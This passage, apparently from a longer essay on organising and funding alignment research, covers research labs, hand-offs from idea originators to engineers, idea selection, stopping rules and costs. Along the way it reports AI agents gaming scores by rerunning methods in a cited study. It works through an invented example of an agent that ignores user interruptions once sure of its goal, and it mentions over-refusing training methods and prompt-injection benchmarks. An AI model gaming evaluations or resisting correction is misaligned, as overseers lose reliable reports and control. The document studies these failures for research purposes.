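FAR.AI, where Alex Turner now works, shows that an organisation can pursue several agendas with far fewer people. Since its founding in 2022, it has researched interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and robustness, or how well a system holds up when someone tries to make it fail. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organisation says it had 15 researchers and planned to have more than 30 within a year. It was also adding a technical governance team and a fellowship for at least 20 people a year.

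FAR AI says that having several major funders helps it stay independent and withstand changes in any one funder's priorities. It also says that its research has influenced safety practices at major labs, but gives no details in the announcement. Its 15 researchers were evidently enough to run more than one line of work. Someone whose idea fits an existing agenda at a laboratory like this could probably get it built sooner by joining than by starting another organisation.

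### What a start-up gains and gives up

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in London in 2022 as a company that would sell products and do alignment research. They argued that a company could attract investment quickly and choose investors who supported its mission, which would let researchers develop their ideas over several years. The founders kept complete control, and Conjecture promised pay competitive with that of the largest technology companies.

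Conjecture had investors who expected a return, so it had to make something people would buy. At launch it was recruiting web developers as well as engineers with supercomputing experience. A company in this position has to keep deciding whether its best engineers should work on the research or on whatever brings in money. AE Studio has faced the same choice, but without investors expecting a return.

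Conjecture also planned to keep its research private by default and to review everything before sharing it. Its stated reason was the danger of spreading harmful information, not commercial secrecy, and a nonprofit could adopt the same policy. Outsiders can't check or build on research that is kept private. Gradient routing would have developed much more slowly if the first team hadn't shared its paper.

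Conjecture's original plan included hosting independent researchers with their own funding and running an incubator for people with new conceptual ideas. Conjecture wanted people who originate ideas and engineers in one organisation, much as Resolution does now. These were intentions at launch, so they don't show how well the combination worked.

A start-up makes most sense when customers want what alignment needs. Goodfire can sell interpretability tools because developers want to understand their models. Luthien, a young organisation introduced by the incubator Catalyze Impact, aims to provide working controls for AI systems as quickly as possible, and companies might well pay for those. Paying customers also show fairly quickly whether a product is useful today. They are less likely to pay for protection against models that don't exist yet, and nobody will buy a theorem about debate. It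 isn't always clear in advance whether an idea suits a company or a nonprofit. Wiser Human, another Catalyze organisation, expected to become a nonprofit but was still exploring the for-profit option.

### What small groups do better

Resolution's founders point out that no small theoretical nonprofit has yet changed how frontier labs train their models, but size may not be the reason. The theory may not be ready, and a larger team wouldn't necessarily make it ready. Inoculation prompting reached production even though it began in small groups.

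A small group can also change direction more easily. When five people decide that their idea has failed, they can start something else the following week. A director with a dozen staff and a research area named after the idea will find this harder, even if sincerely committed to following the evidence. FROs limit the problem by closing after a few years. A permanent laboratory has no closing date, so it needs another way to end a research area without passing judgement on the people who work there.

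Separate organisations also allow more independent judgement. Ten small groups with different leaders and funders will make different mistakes, and some will pursue ideas that the others think are foolish. Resolution's directors have a lot of freedom, but one person oversees them all and one funder currently pays for everything. They will also share offices and software, and will soon share many assumptions. The founders know this, and say they will support smaller organisations and may make grants to them. It is harder to predict whether they would fund someone who thought Resolution's whole approach was wrong.

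Small groups do waste effort. The duplicated work on inoculation prompting was useful because it gave results on different models, but it would have been much less welcome if each experiment had taken three years.

### When to start something new

Most early-stage ideas should begin as projects lasting a few months. An originator can usually learn more from a small prototype than from designing an organisation, and neither gradient routing nor inoculation prompting has needed its own organisation. An idea may need one from the start if no small prototype would be informative. For example, a hardware check that works in a simulation may fail on a real chip, and a new approach to security needs testing against real attackers.

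The work should also need the same people for several years. If an idea requires four engineers for six months, AE Studio or an existing laboratory can supply them. If it requires chip designers, cryptographers and data-centre specialists to develop one system together, people on short contracts would take knowledge with them each time they left. An FRO is the natural choice when the founders can describe the finished tool and name some of its future users. A standing laboratory suits a set of related questions with no obvious end, but its founders should be able to explain what the researchers would do together that they couldn't do by visiting each other.

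Before founding an organisation, the originator should ask existing ones whether they would take the idea on, and find out why if they refuse. If a company refuses because the idea conflicts with its interests or because nobody there has the right skills, that is a reason to start a new organisation. If several places refuse because they doubt the idea, a better experiment would be more useful.

A new organisation also needs someone who wants to run it. Convergent's experience suggests that scientists can learn to manage, but not that everyone who originates an idea should try. Because experienced leaders are so scarce, the organisation may have to take its managers from another safety team, and the decision to start it should account for that team's loss.

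Time is another reason not to start a new organisation. An FRO that started at the end of 2026 would close between 2029 and 2033, and Irving's forecast for superintelligence is earlier than nearly all of that range. Founders who agree with him should choose a project that is useful before it is finished, or join an existing team. Those who expect slower progress have time to spend a year hiring and planning.

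A team can make this choice in stages. Marblestone and Gamick want funding that would let a project tackle its first few problems and show whether a full FRO is practical. ARIA's residency offered some of this for the planning stage. It took six months of each team's time, and three of the five teams were not among the FROs that launched in April. A hardware team could use the same amount of time to build one working component and ask a data-centre operator to try it.

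## What is lost when one person has the idea and others build it?

An originator who hands an idea to engineers, whether at AE Studio or in an agency programme, has to describe it, and the description leaves out much of what the originator knows, such as which details matter and which results would be surprising. The engineers fill the gaps themselves and may test a different idea without anyone noticing. A failed prototype may then show only that the team built the wrong thing, and a successful one may implement something easier than the original idea. This is the main argument for having the same people think of an idea and build it.

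### What a description leaves out

Machine learning researchers meet this problem when they rebuild each other's work from published papers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort the missing knowledge into types borrowed from the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge comes from practice, such as recognising from a training log that something is wrong. Collective knowledge is a field's shared habits, such as the usual way to prepare data. Li and colleagues built an AI system to recover this missing knowledge from related papers, their code and repeated test runs. On 40 recent papers, the performance of the system's code still differed from that of the original code by about 10% on average.

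Small omissions can change a result considerably. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had AI agents redo published astronomy studies from public data. They found that 11 of 13 papers from *Nature* left at least one choice to the reader. They looked more closely at another paper, which estimated how widely a group of old stars spreads around the centre of the Milky Way. The paper left open which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky and whether to correct a known error in the distance measurements. These choices allowed twelve reasonable analyses, with answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one matched the published figure of about 2.7.

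The agents had read the size of the distance correction in the paper, but didn't connect it with this calculation until they had run all twelve versions and seen the difference it made. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once. So a longer description won't necessarily help, because the builder also has to know which parts of it matter.

Talking to the originator probably helps. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162. For 50 papers, he wrote to the authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. But authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) raises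 this possibility, and adds that large replication studies in other fields found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff also did all the implementing himself, so another programmer might have struggled with different papers. Discouragingly for alignment, he had less success with theoretical papers than with empirical ones, and he never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster.

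Builders in these studies had little more than a text to work from. A team that meets the idea's originator every week, as AE Studio's teams do, can ask about anything that seems unclear, but it won't ask about a gap it has filled without noticing.

### One claim, three prototypes

Suppose a theorist claims that an AI agent will accept correction more readily if it is uncertain about its goal. (The claim resembles a real line of research on why an AI might let people switch it off, but this project and its results are invented.) A building team decides to interrupt an agent partway through its tasks and count how often it stops. An ordinary agent stops 70% of the time. The engineers could reasonably make the agent uncertain in any of these ways:

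| What the team builds | Invented result | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt telling the agent that it may have misunderstood the task | It stops 95% of the time | The idea works and costs almost nothing |
| Training on ratings with random errors, so that the agent never sees a clear goal | It stops 68% of the time and does its tasks worse | The idea is wrong |
| Training with several possible goals, where people usually interrupt only if the agent is pursuing the wrong one | It stops 96% of the time early in a task and 72% near the end | The idea works until the agent has worked out its goal |

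The theorist meant the version with several possible goals. In her argument, uncertainty helps because it gives the agent something to learn from an interruption. Say the agent thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 20% chance of costing 20. On average, carrying on is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points

and stopping is worth nothing, so an agent that learns nothing from the interruption will carry on. Now suppose people always interrupt a bad plan, and interrupt a good one by mistake 10% of the time. After an interruption, the chance that the plan is bad rises to

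0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

and carrying on would cost about 11 points on average, so the agent has a reason to stop. Later in the task, when it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the plan is bad, an interruption raises this to just 9%. Carrying on is then worth about 7 points, and the agent ignores the user.

Random errors in the ratings don't make the agent reason this way, because they tend to average out over training and the agent pursues the average goal about as confidently as before. The prototype's failure is therefore no evidence against the theorist's argument. The prompt, on the other hand, could succeed even if the argument were wrong, because the agent may simply take the prompt as a hint to be obedient. If the team had written "Please be careful" instead, it might have seen the same 95%. The project would have drifted from a claim about uncertainty to the easier question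 of whether a prompt can make a model more compliant.

No code review would find a mistake in any of the three. The theorist thought it was obvious that the agent must treat a correction as evidence about its goal, so she left out the half a sentence that would have said so.

Different teams can turn the same idea into studies that give opposite results. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), 15 research teams independently designed studies of the same five psychology hypotheses, with more than 15,000 participants in total. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. The teams' skill explained almost none of the variation. Machine learning experiments are easier to repeat exactly than studies of moral judgement, but engineers still have to choose what to build.

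### Checks to make before building

The theorist could have prevented most of this confusion in an afternoon by writing down what she expected and why. Her argument implies that the agent will resist more as it becomes surer of its goal, so she would predict that it stops less often at the end of a task than at the start. If the agent with the new prompt stopped equally often throughout, the team would have good reason to suspect that its 95% came from something else. Researchers can make such predictions with some skill, as in the psychology project, where other scientists' forecasts correlated with the results.

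The theorist should also approve the measure. An agent that freezes at every interruption gets a perfect score on a simple count of stops, whatever it believes. She would want to compare agents that are sure of their goal with otherwise identical agents that are unsure, because her claim is about that difference.

The most useful check is probably a toy task with a known answer, using exactly the odds in the calculation above. A correct agent stops when there is a 20% chance that its plan is bad and carries on when the chance is 1%. The agent trained on faulty ratings would probably carry on in both cases, and the prompted one would probably stop in both. The engineers would learn that the fault was in the prototype before they had done much work on it.

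Engineers need this kind of help because they can't easily tell whether a result makes scientific sense, and a known case gives them a little of the scientist's judgement in a form they can run. *Some challenges facing software engineers developing software for scientists* (Segal, 2009) drew on field studies of engineers working for biologists and space scientists. The scientists judged software by a gut instinct that came from their expertise, and the engineers had no such instinct. The biologists also thought that a request such as "we need to record experiments in a structured way" was enough to start from, but the engineers needed a great deal of time to work out what it meant in detail.

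When a version takes few resources to build, the team can build several, as Wang and colleagues did. They specified all twelve analyses in advance and never used the published answer to choose between them. If an idea works in only one of several versions, the originator should have to explain why. Building several versions is practical for a prompt or a small model, but seldom for a large training run.

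### How frontier labs describe the roles

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in a 2021 essay that the company drew no hard line between researchers and engineers. An earlier version of its careers page, *Join the team*, explained that large models had removed the boundary, and all technical staff shared one job title. The current page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still tells applicants that engineers do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering. It adds that all of Anthropic's papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

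Other labs describe themselves similarly. Google DeepMind considers everyone on its AGI safety team a "member of technical staff" and expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. OpenAI advertises three roles on a team that automates research in a single posting, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, and wants people who move easily between research and implementation.

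These are recruitment pages, so they show how the labs want to work, not necessarily how they do. Anthropic also acknowledged on the earlier page that its candidates fell into two groups by experience, and it interviewed each group differently. The labs evidently still hire specialists, but they put them in the same team, where an engineer can ask a small question without waiting for a meeting. Google DeepMind also shares some ideas with outside projects. Its safety researchers often have ideas that don't need a lab's resources, and the team encourages them to advise such projects if they want to.

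### Engineers on loan to scientists

Universities have much more experience than anyone in alignment of lending engineers to researchers. Their research software engineers are professional programmers who work on scientists' projects. The job title dates from 2012, and the number of these groups at UK universities has since grown from one to about 40, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Our impact*.

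In Princeton's research software engineering group, which had 18 staff in September 2022, each engineer works for a partner, such as a department or a single professor, typically for one to three years at first (Cosden, 2022, *An RSE Group Model*). The partner sets the priorities for about 85% of the engineer's time, and the rest goes to training and work with other engineers, including code review. Cosden, who directs the group, observed that engineers could contribute much more deeply after one or two years with the same partner. An engineer who joins an alignment project for six months would leave well before then. But during a long partnership, the engineer gradually becomes the person who holds the project's unwritten knowledge. When an engineer leaves, Cosden writes, the project can stall completely until a replacement has settled in.

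Other universities try to shorten the learning period. *Research Software Development & Management in Universities* (2019) reports that Manchester's engineers often spent about half their time on a project, and that they learned a new subject faster when they joined the research group. At Newcastle, a team of about 25 spends around 15% of its time helping academics plan projects and include software engineering in their proposals, according to an article from ETAPS, which runs software conferences. This gives the engineers a chance to question the plan before it is fixed.

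Nobody knows how much these engineers improve the science. Bock, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding the Impact of Research Software Engineers on Scientific Software Development* that no one has investigated this systematically, and they have started to do so. On a later poster, Bock and colleagues reported data from 17 interviews and from 54 projects involving 39 engineers and 1,018 scientists. Long engagements gave engineers time to learn the science, while short ones let them change projects and pick up new tools. The interviews were all with engineers or their managers, but the team also plans to interview the scientists, who are better placed to say what the engineers misunderstood.

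The misunderstandings persist even when everyone is in one team. In *When Domains Collide*, Feng, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) studied teams in which engineers and experts in fields such as biology and physics jointly own the software. They interviewed 12 engineers and 12 experts at Microsoft, then surveyed 293 people, nearly all from open-source projects. They identified 21 sources of friction and concluded that such collaboration "fails quietly, at the boundary of assumptions, not ability". They didn't compare these teams with ones that hand work over, so joint ownership may still reduce misunderstandings.

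The university studies may understate the harm misunderstandings do in alignment research. A biologist usually wants a program that works and can tell whether it does, but someone with an alignment idea wants to know whether it is true, and a misunderstanding can change the answer.

Far more data exists on how scientific teams divide the thinking. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements of who did what on a paper to separate authors who led the work, for example by conceiving or designing it, from those who only supported it. They trained a model on these to estimate the roles behind 16.4 million papers. Teams with a smaller share of leaders produced papers that were less novel and more often developed existing ideas. These papers had more citations in the first ten years but fewer after twenty. The pattern held when the same person moved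 between teams, though Xu and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Perhaps teams divide the work more strictly when the question is already settled.

If the pattern applies to alignment, a strict division would suit GRAM, which developed a published method, better than Graziano's project, where the team had to find the question as it went along. But the categories don't match exactly, because an engineer at AE Studio who designs the experiments and writes the paper would count as a leader.

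### The case for dividing the work

Scientists normally divide the work. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), an analysis of 730,914 papers, found a consistent division of labour even in the writing. A theorist who spent two years learning to run large training jobs would produce less theory. Xu and colleagues found that leaders published more in hierarchical teams, but supporting members published less.

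An existing team can also start sooner. Cosden notes that researchers rarely have time to recruit and manage engineers properly, which is one reason departments join Princeton's group even when they pay the whole salary. However, Segal found that professional engineers took far longer to do the work than scientists expected, partly because they wrote software that other people could maintain. A team building a prototype should skip much of that extra work, since it may throw the code away.

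Engineers who didn't have the idea should find it easier to accept that it is wrong. An originator who builds alone makes all the small choices involved and can keep changing them until the result looks right. A separate team has less reason to do this, but it still has some. AE Studio's researchers want publications, and the company wants originators to bring it more work, which a leading researcher may be less likely to do after being told that their favourite idea has failed.

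A hand-over also tests whether other people can use the idea. If a frontier lab adopts a method, its own engineers will have to implement it, perhaps from little more than a paper. A method that works only when its originator adjusts every setting is likely to fail at that point, and finding this out earlier wastes less work.

Separating having the idea from building it is reasonable when the originator can say in advance what the prototype must do in a known case. An originator who can't do this yet should sit with the engineers for the first few weeks, or build a crude version alone before handing anything over.

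### Terms to agree at the start

Princeton's group gives prospective partners a written guide that covers topics from choosing projects to where the engineers will sit. Cosden says it greatly reduced questions and made partnerships start more smoothly. An alignment project needs a similar document, which could be short.

It should state who may change the question. The building team needs freedom to change its methods, but it should get the originator's written agreement before changing the claim or the main measure. In the invented project, switching from several possible goals to a prompt would count as changing the claim. A dated list of these changes would let readers see whether a successful prototype still tests the original idea.

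Either side should be able to stop its own part of the work. AE Studio doesn't explain in its advert for research managers what happens if a manager wants to drop a project and the originator disagrees. A fair rule would let the engineers leave but require them to hand over the code and results, so that the originator could continue elsewhere. The originator could withdraw too, but should not be able to cancel an experiment because it is going badly.

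Cosden advises everyone to discuss authorship as early as possible, and to include an engineer as a co-author if the paper would have been impossible without them. Nearly every engineer who builds an alignment prototype would meet this standard. The order of names is harder to settle. The GRAM paper lists its builders first and Cloud last, which is a workable precedent when the engineers run most of the experiments. The authorship agreement should also let an originator who rejects the conclusions remove their name without blocking the paper.

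Code ownership causes trouble when people become attached to their code. In one of Segal's field studies, engineers tried to build scientists' own programs into shared software, and she concluded that a scientist in this position will be very reluctant to allow radical changes to the program. She recommends treating such code as a throwaway prototype that shows what the scientist wants. For alignment work, the simplest solution is a licence that lets both sides use and change the code, whoever owns it. The two sides should list any exceptions, such as a lab's confidential training methods, before work begins.

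People easily forget to include the right to publish a negative result in the agreement, because everyone hopes for a positive one. When a prototype fails, the originator may blame the engineers, the engineers may blame the idea, and neither may want to write it up. If the funder's conditions allow it, the agreement could let either side publish after 60 days, with space for the other to reply. The write-up should include the original prediction, every version the team tried and the result on the known case. If the prototype failed the known case, the team should report that its implementation was wrong and that the idea remains untested.

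## How should ideas be chosen, and when should a project stop?

Any organisation that builds other people's ideas has to turn most of them down. AE Studio's argument for trying as many as possible is a piece of simple probability. In its 2023 list of neglected approaches, AE Studio supposed that there are n unexplored ideas, each with a probability p of being crucial to progress in alignment. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is crucial is

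1 − (1 − p)^n

If each idea has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 ideas and over 99% for 1,000. AE Studio called this a highly simplified model, but the conclusion still guides its work. On its current website, the company promises "many shots on goal" and says it wants to find out quickly which ideas are real.

The 1% is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were 0.1%, the chance of at least one success among 100 ideas would be under 10%. The formula also has problems that a better estimate of p wouldn't fix.

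### How many shots does anyone get?

A small organisation has a lot to gain from choosing ideas well, since a crucial idea is useful only if somebody builds it. If each idea has a 1% chance of being crucial, an organisation that can build only ten, chosen at random, has a 9.6% chance of including a crucial one. Finding ten ideas with a 3% chance each would raise that to 26%, about the same as building thirty at random.

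The argument works better for a large funder, or for the field as a whole. Ten organisations that each build ten ideas have a 63% chance of at least one success between them, provided they don't all pick the same ten.

The ideas may also fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all of them fail for a shared reason, perhaps because future AI systems work so differently from today's that no result carries over. If that doesn't happen, each idea has a 2% chance of being crucial, so its overall chance is still 1%. The chance that at least one of 100 ideas is crucial then falls from 63% to 43%, and even 1,000 ideas can't raise it above 50%. For ten ideas it hardly changes (9.1% instead of 9.6%), so shared failure matters mainly for large portfolios.

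In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment methods to find out how much protection developers would get from using several at once. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions.

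Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which alignment methods could fail. They judged that six of the seven methods they examined could fail if models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The three methods that are easiest to add to current training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai based their analysis on the literature, without experiments, and call it exploratory. If they are roughly right, a portfolio needs varied ideas as well as many of them, and a tenth version of self-other overlap would add much less than a first attempt at an unrelated idea.

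### What does passing a test prove?

Building a prototype tests an idea, but the result may be wrong. If ten out of 1,000 ideas are good, and 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones pass the test, then eight good ideas and 99 bad ones pass. Only about 7% of the ideas that pass are good.

The quality of the test matters as much as the number of ideas tested. Testing ten times as many ideas would find ten times as many good ones, but the share of passing ideas that are good would stay at 7%. That share would rise only to 9% if every good idea passed, but to 45% if 1% of the bad ideas passed instead of 10%.

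The drug industry is a long-running example of attempts getting cheaper without tests improving. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though companies could make and screen molecules far more cheaply. In their mathematical model of drug discovery, good candidates are rare and each stage of testing filters out some of the bad ones. In the model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and outcomes in patients could offset a tenfold, or even a 100-fold, change in the number of candidates a company can screen.

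Scannell and Bosley also offer a hypothesis for why tests might get worse over time. A laboratory model that predicts well leads to good treatments, and researchers move on to diseases for which they have only poor models. Something similar could happen in alignment, with developers fixing the flaws that benchmarks measure well and leaving those that nobody knows how to measure.

A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first. In the example above, a second such test with the same odds of passing would raise the share of good ideas among those that pass from 7% to 39%. But a second set of burglar stories would probably mislead researchers in the same way as the first, in which case the share would barely rise.

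A single alignment benchmark can be very misleading. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. In one experiment, the agents could see their scores on only one prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. When agents worked on several benchmarks at once, their methods carried over much better.

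Some bad methods do particularly well on a narrow test. Chen and colleagues rejected some methods because they made a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On a benchmark made up of harmful requests, those methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted methods, because the benchmark did not penalise refusing harmless requests.

Luck is another source of false positives. Chen and colleagues warn that their best method for each problem was chosen from about 150, which biases its score upwards. If scores have a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 useless methods will appear to improve the model by about eight points, and the best of ten by nearly five. An organisation that builds ten ideas should retest the winner on fresh data before publicising it.

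### Which ideas deserve a place?

AE Studio used three criteria for its 2023 list of ideas: each had to have a reasonable chance of helping, be largely unexplored, and be something the company could contribute to. The first two are the familiar criteria of importance and neglect. Neglect matters because someone else will probably test a popular idea soon anyway. An idea with a 1% chance of helping may be a better choice than one with a 2% chance if nobody else will test the first and three labs are already building the second.

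An idea should also be reasonably easy to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, then trying the simplest methods on it before inventing new ones. Under that approach, a comparison like the one between GRAM and LoRA would come near the start of a project. But an organisation that puts too much weight on testability will fill its portfolio with ideas that suit existing benchmarks, and other people are often pursuing those ideas already.

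AE Studio's formula has no term for harm. If each idea independently has a 0.5% chance of doing serious damage, building 100 of them gives a 39% chance that at least one does. The company recognised the problem in its original list, noting for example that brain-computer interfaces could also make people with bad intentions more competent. It said that an agenda with unavoidable risks is not viable. That is a good rule, but somebody still has to decide which risks are avoidable.

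According to *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, AE Studio prioritises ideas with a "negative alignment tax", meaning methods that make a model more capable as well as safer. Developers gain by adopting such a method, so it is more likely to reach a production model. However, this criterion may conflict with variety. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the methods that were least burdensome for developers had the most weaknesses in common, and the two with the fewest weaknesses were the most burdensome. A portfolio chosen entirely for easy adoption could contain many ideas that fail for the same reasons.

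### Who should judge?

Experts seem to be poor at predicting which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts 45 pairs of ideas about language models, across five topics including alignment, and asked which idea in each pair had worked better. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below chance. The best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, was right 60% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool for searching papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

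The sample is small, and Wen and colleagues chose difficult pairs from published comparisons, so the experts may be much better at spotting a hopeless idea. But they agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that an idea will work. Mathematical complexity also often misled the experts.

Longer projects show a similar pattern. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each built a randomly assigned idea written by either a person or an AI, spending 103 hours on average. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Their scores mostly correlated only weakly with the scores reviewers had given the ideas before anyone built them.

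General-purpose AI models have since become useful for judging ideas, at least for some problems. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 changes on performance in eight machine learning competition tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea would give about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one.

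A better judge can make up for having fewer ideas. Under the same statistical model, raising the correlation between predictions and results from 0.5 to 0.65 helps about as much as having 1,000 ideas to choose from instead of 100. But even Opus 5.5 was much better at some tasks than others, and all five models underestimated the largest changes, which makes them less useful for finding long shots. The tasks also had clear scores, which many alignment ideas lack. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run first, but can't replace the experiments.

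A committee that funds only the ideas its members agree on would be bad at finding neglected ones. It would be better to have experts and AI models remove ideas with obvious faults, then let each judge back one idea that the others dislike. Small experiments can settle some of the remaining disagreements.

### What if an idea is neglected for good reason?

Perhaps nobody is working on an idea because competent people have looked at it and seen that it won't work. Some may have tried it and never published the failure. Neglect would then be evidence against an idea, and a company that searches for neglected ideas would be selecting ones that others had already rejected.

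AE Studio replies by explaining why others might have overlooked an idea. For research on how the brain produces empathy and similar behaviour, it guessed that people confuse learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will resemble it. It also thought that researchers trained in mathematics and computer science might see little of the latest cognitive science. An enthusiast can invent an explanation like this for almost any idea, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the team could check it by asking a few researchers who know both fields whether they had considered the idea and, if so, what put them off.

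How much neglect should count against an idea depends on how well other researchers choose. If 1% of ideas are good, and other teams take up half of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, about 0.6% of the remaining ideas are good. Neglect then nearly halves the chance that an idea is good, but the remaining ideas are still worth searching. If researchers choose no better than the experts in Wen and colleagues' study, neglect is almost no evidence about an idea's quality. If they are much better at recognising hopeless ideas, as seems likely, neglect should count for more.

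### How does staged funding work?

Staged funding means paying for a small pilot first, and for the full prototype only if the pilot goes well. Suppose a funder has $2 million and one idea in ten is worth building. A full prototype costs $400,000. A pilot costs $40,000, and 80% of good ideas pass it. The funder could build five ideas without piloting them, or spend $800,000 on piloting 20 ideas and then build three of those that pass.

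| Plan | Share of bad ideas that pass | Full prototypes | Good ideas among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilots | Not applicable | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20 good pilots | 20% | 3 | About 0.9 |
| 20 poor pilots | 60% | 3 | About 0.4 |

Good pilots let the funder find nearly twice as many good ideas while building fewer prototypes, but a funder whose pilots are poor would do better to skip them. Staging also works badly for ideas that can't produce results at small scale.

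Some evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for ambitious energy research, which manages projects in this way. Its staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project while it is running, whereas most public funders intervene very little after making a grant. *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020) found that projects whose budget or schedule the staff cut were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up a similar size. It concludes that active management can make research funding more productive when an agency is also willing to take big risks at the start. The cut projects may have done worse because staff were good at spotting weak ones, but a cut can also disrupt a project that was doing well.

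### Why did Convergent Research change its milestones?

Staged funding needs a way to decide when a project has earned its next payment. Convergent Research at first copied its approach to milestones from agencies such as DARPA, which write numerical goals into their contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could rarely predict the right milestones years ahead, and that they learned most from things going wrong. The teams also couldn't copy start-ups, which measure progress by users or revenue.

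Convergent now advises an FRO to keep one clear long-term aim and adapt its intermediate goals as it learns. The team revises its near-term goals several times a year and lists practical tasks for each quarter, such as rerunning a set of samples. It also sets points at which it will test the premise of the whole project and perhaps abandon it.

Gradient routing can illustrate the difference, although nobody ran it as an FRO. The fixed aim might have been to let developers remove dangerous knowledge without training a second model. A contract written in 2024 might have required the team to reach a certain score with the original method by month nine, which would have given them a reason to keep improving a method that damaged the whole model. With adaptable goals, the team could have switched to something like SGTM. They might have tested the premise with an experiment in which half the labels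 were missing, and stopped if the method did no better than filtering.

If goals are adaptable, a failing team can keep changing them. Convergent tries to prevent this by sitting on each FRO's board and holding the team to its most important milestones. It also helps teams argue for a change of direction and deals with their funders. It therefore knows each project well, but it also has an interest in its FROs succeeding, so it isn't a completely independent judge. Marblestone and Gamick give no example of an FRO that closed because its premise had failed.

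Their experience also shows a practical problem with staging. A fast-moving FRO finds it hard to raise more money halfway through, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. A sensible compromise would be for funders to commit the whole sum but release the second part only if the project passes a test agreed in advance. The team wouldn't have to spend months fundraising, and the funder could still end its support if the project failed the test.

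### Why is it hard to stop?

Nearly everyone involved in a prototype wants it to work. The team building it and the originator of the idea both benefit from a positive result, and the funder wants to show that the money was well spent. A failure often has several possible explanations, including a faulty implementation, so people can usually make a reasonable case for one more attempt.

Sometimes the argument is correct, as it was for Graziano's project. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being good. Each attempt succeeds 30% of the time if the idea is good and 5% of the time, by accident, if it is bad. After three failures, the chance that the idea is good falls to about 4%, and after six it is below 2%. A seventh attempt that takes an afternoon may still be worthwhile, but one that takes three months probably isn't. Repeated attempts also make a false positive more likely. A bad idea has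 a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, and a paper that reports only the success will look convincing.

AI agents do this too, even though they have no careers to protect. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they examined, and in two-thirds of those cases an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score. To make the results harder to reinterpret, they required each agent to describe its method in full before training began, then froze the description. A separate program did the scoring. Human teams could adopt both rules, with someone outside the project running the final test.

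Time limits also help. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends them for open-ended exploration, where researchers can easily spend months on something that is merely interesting. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the same team's move from ambitious attempts to work out exactly how models function to work that researchers can check on today's models. The team didn't have to close to change direction, and it already had other problems to work on.

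Even Dalrymple needed a colleague to suggest cancelling ARIA's machine-learning award, and a team whose jobs depend on a single idea will find such a decision much harder. An organisation can make the decision easier by choosing the next project before the current one reaches its test, and by telling the engineers that they will move to it whatever the result.

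## Who pays, and what does the money require?

Who pays for the work affects which ideas get built, how long the engineers stay, and how easily a team can drop a failing idea or publish the failure.

### The price of a six-month project

Take a project that needs three engineers for six months and half of a research manager's time. Assume that everyone earns $210,000 a year, the midpoint of the range that AE Studio advertises for research managers. With 30% added for overheads, the staff cost is

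3.5 people × $210,000 × 0.5 years × 1.3 = $477,750

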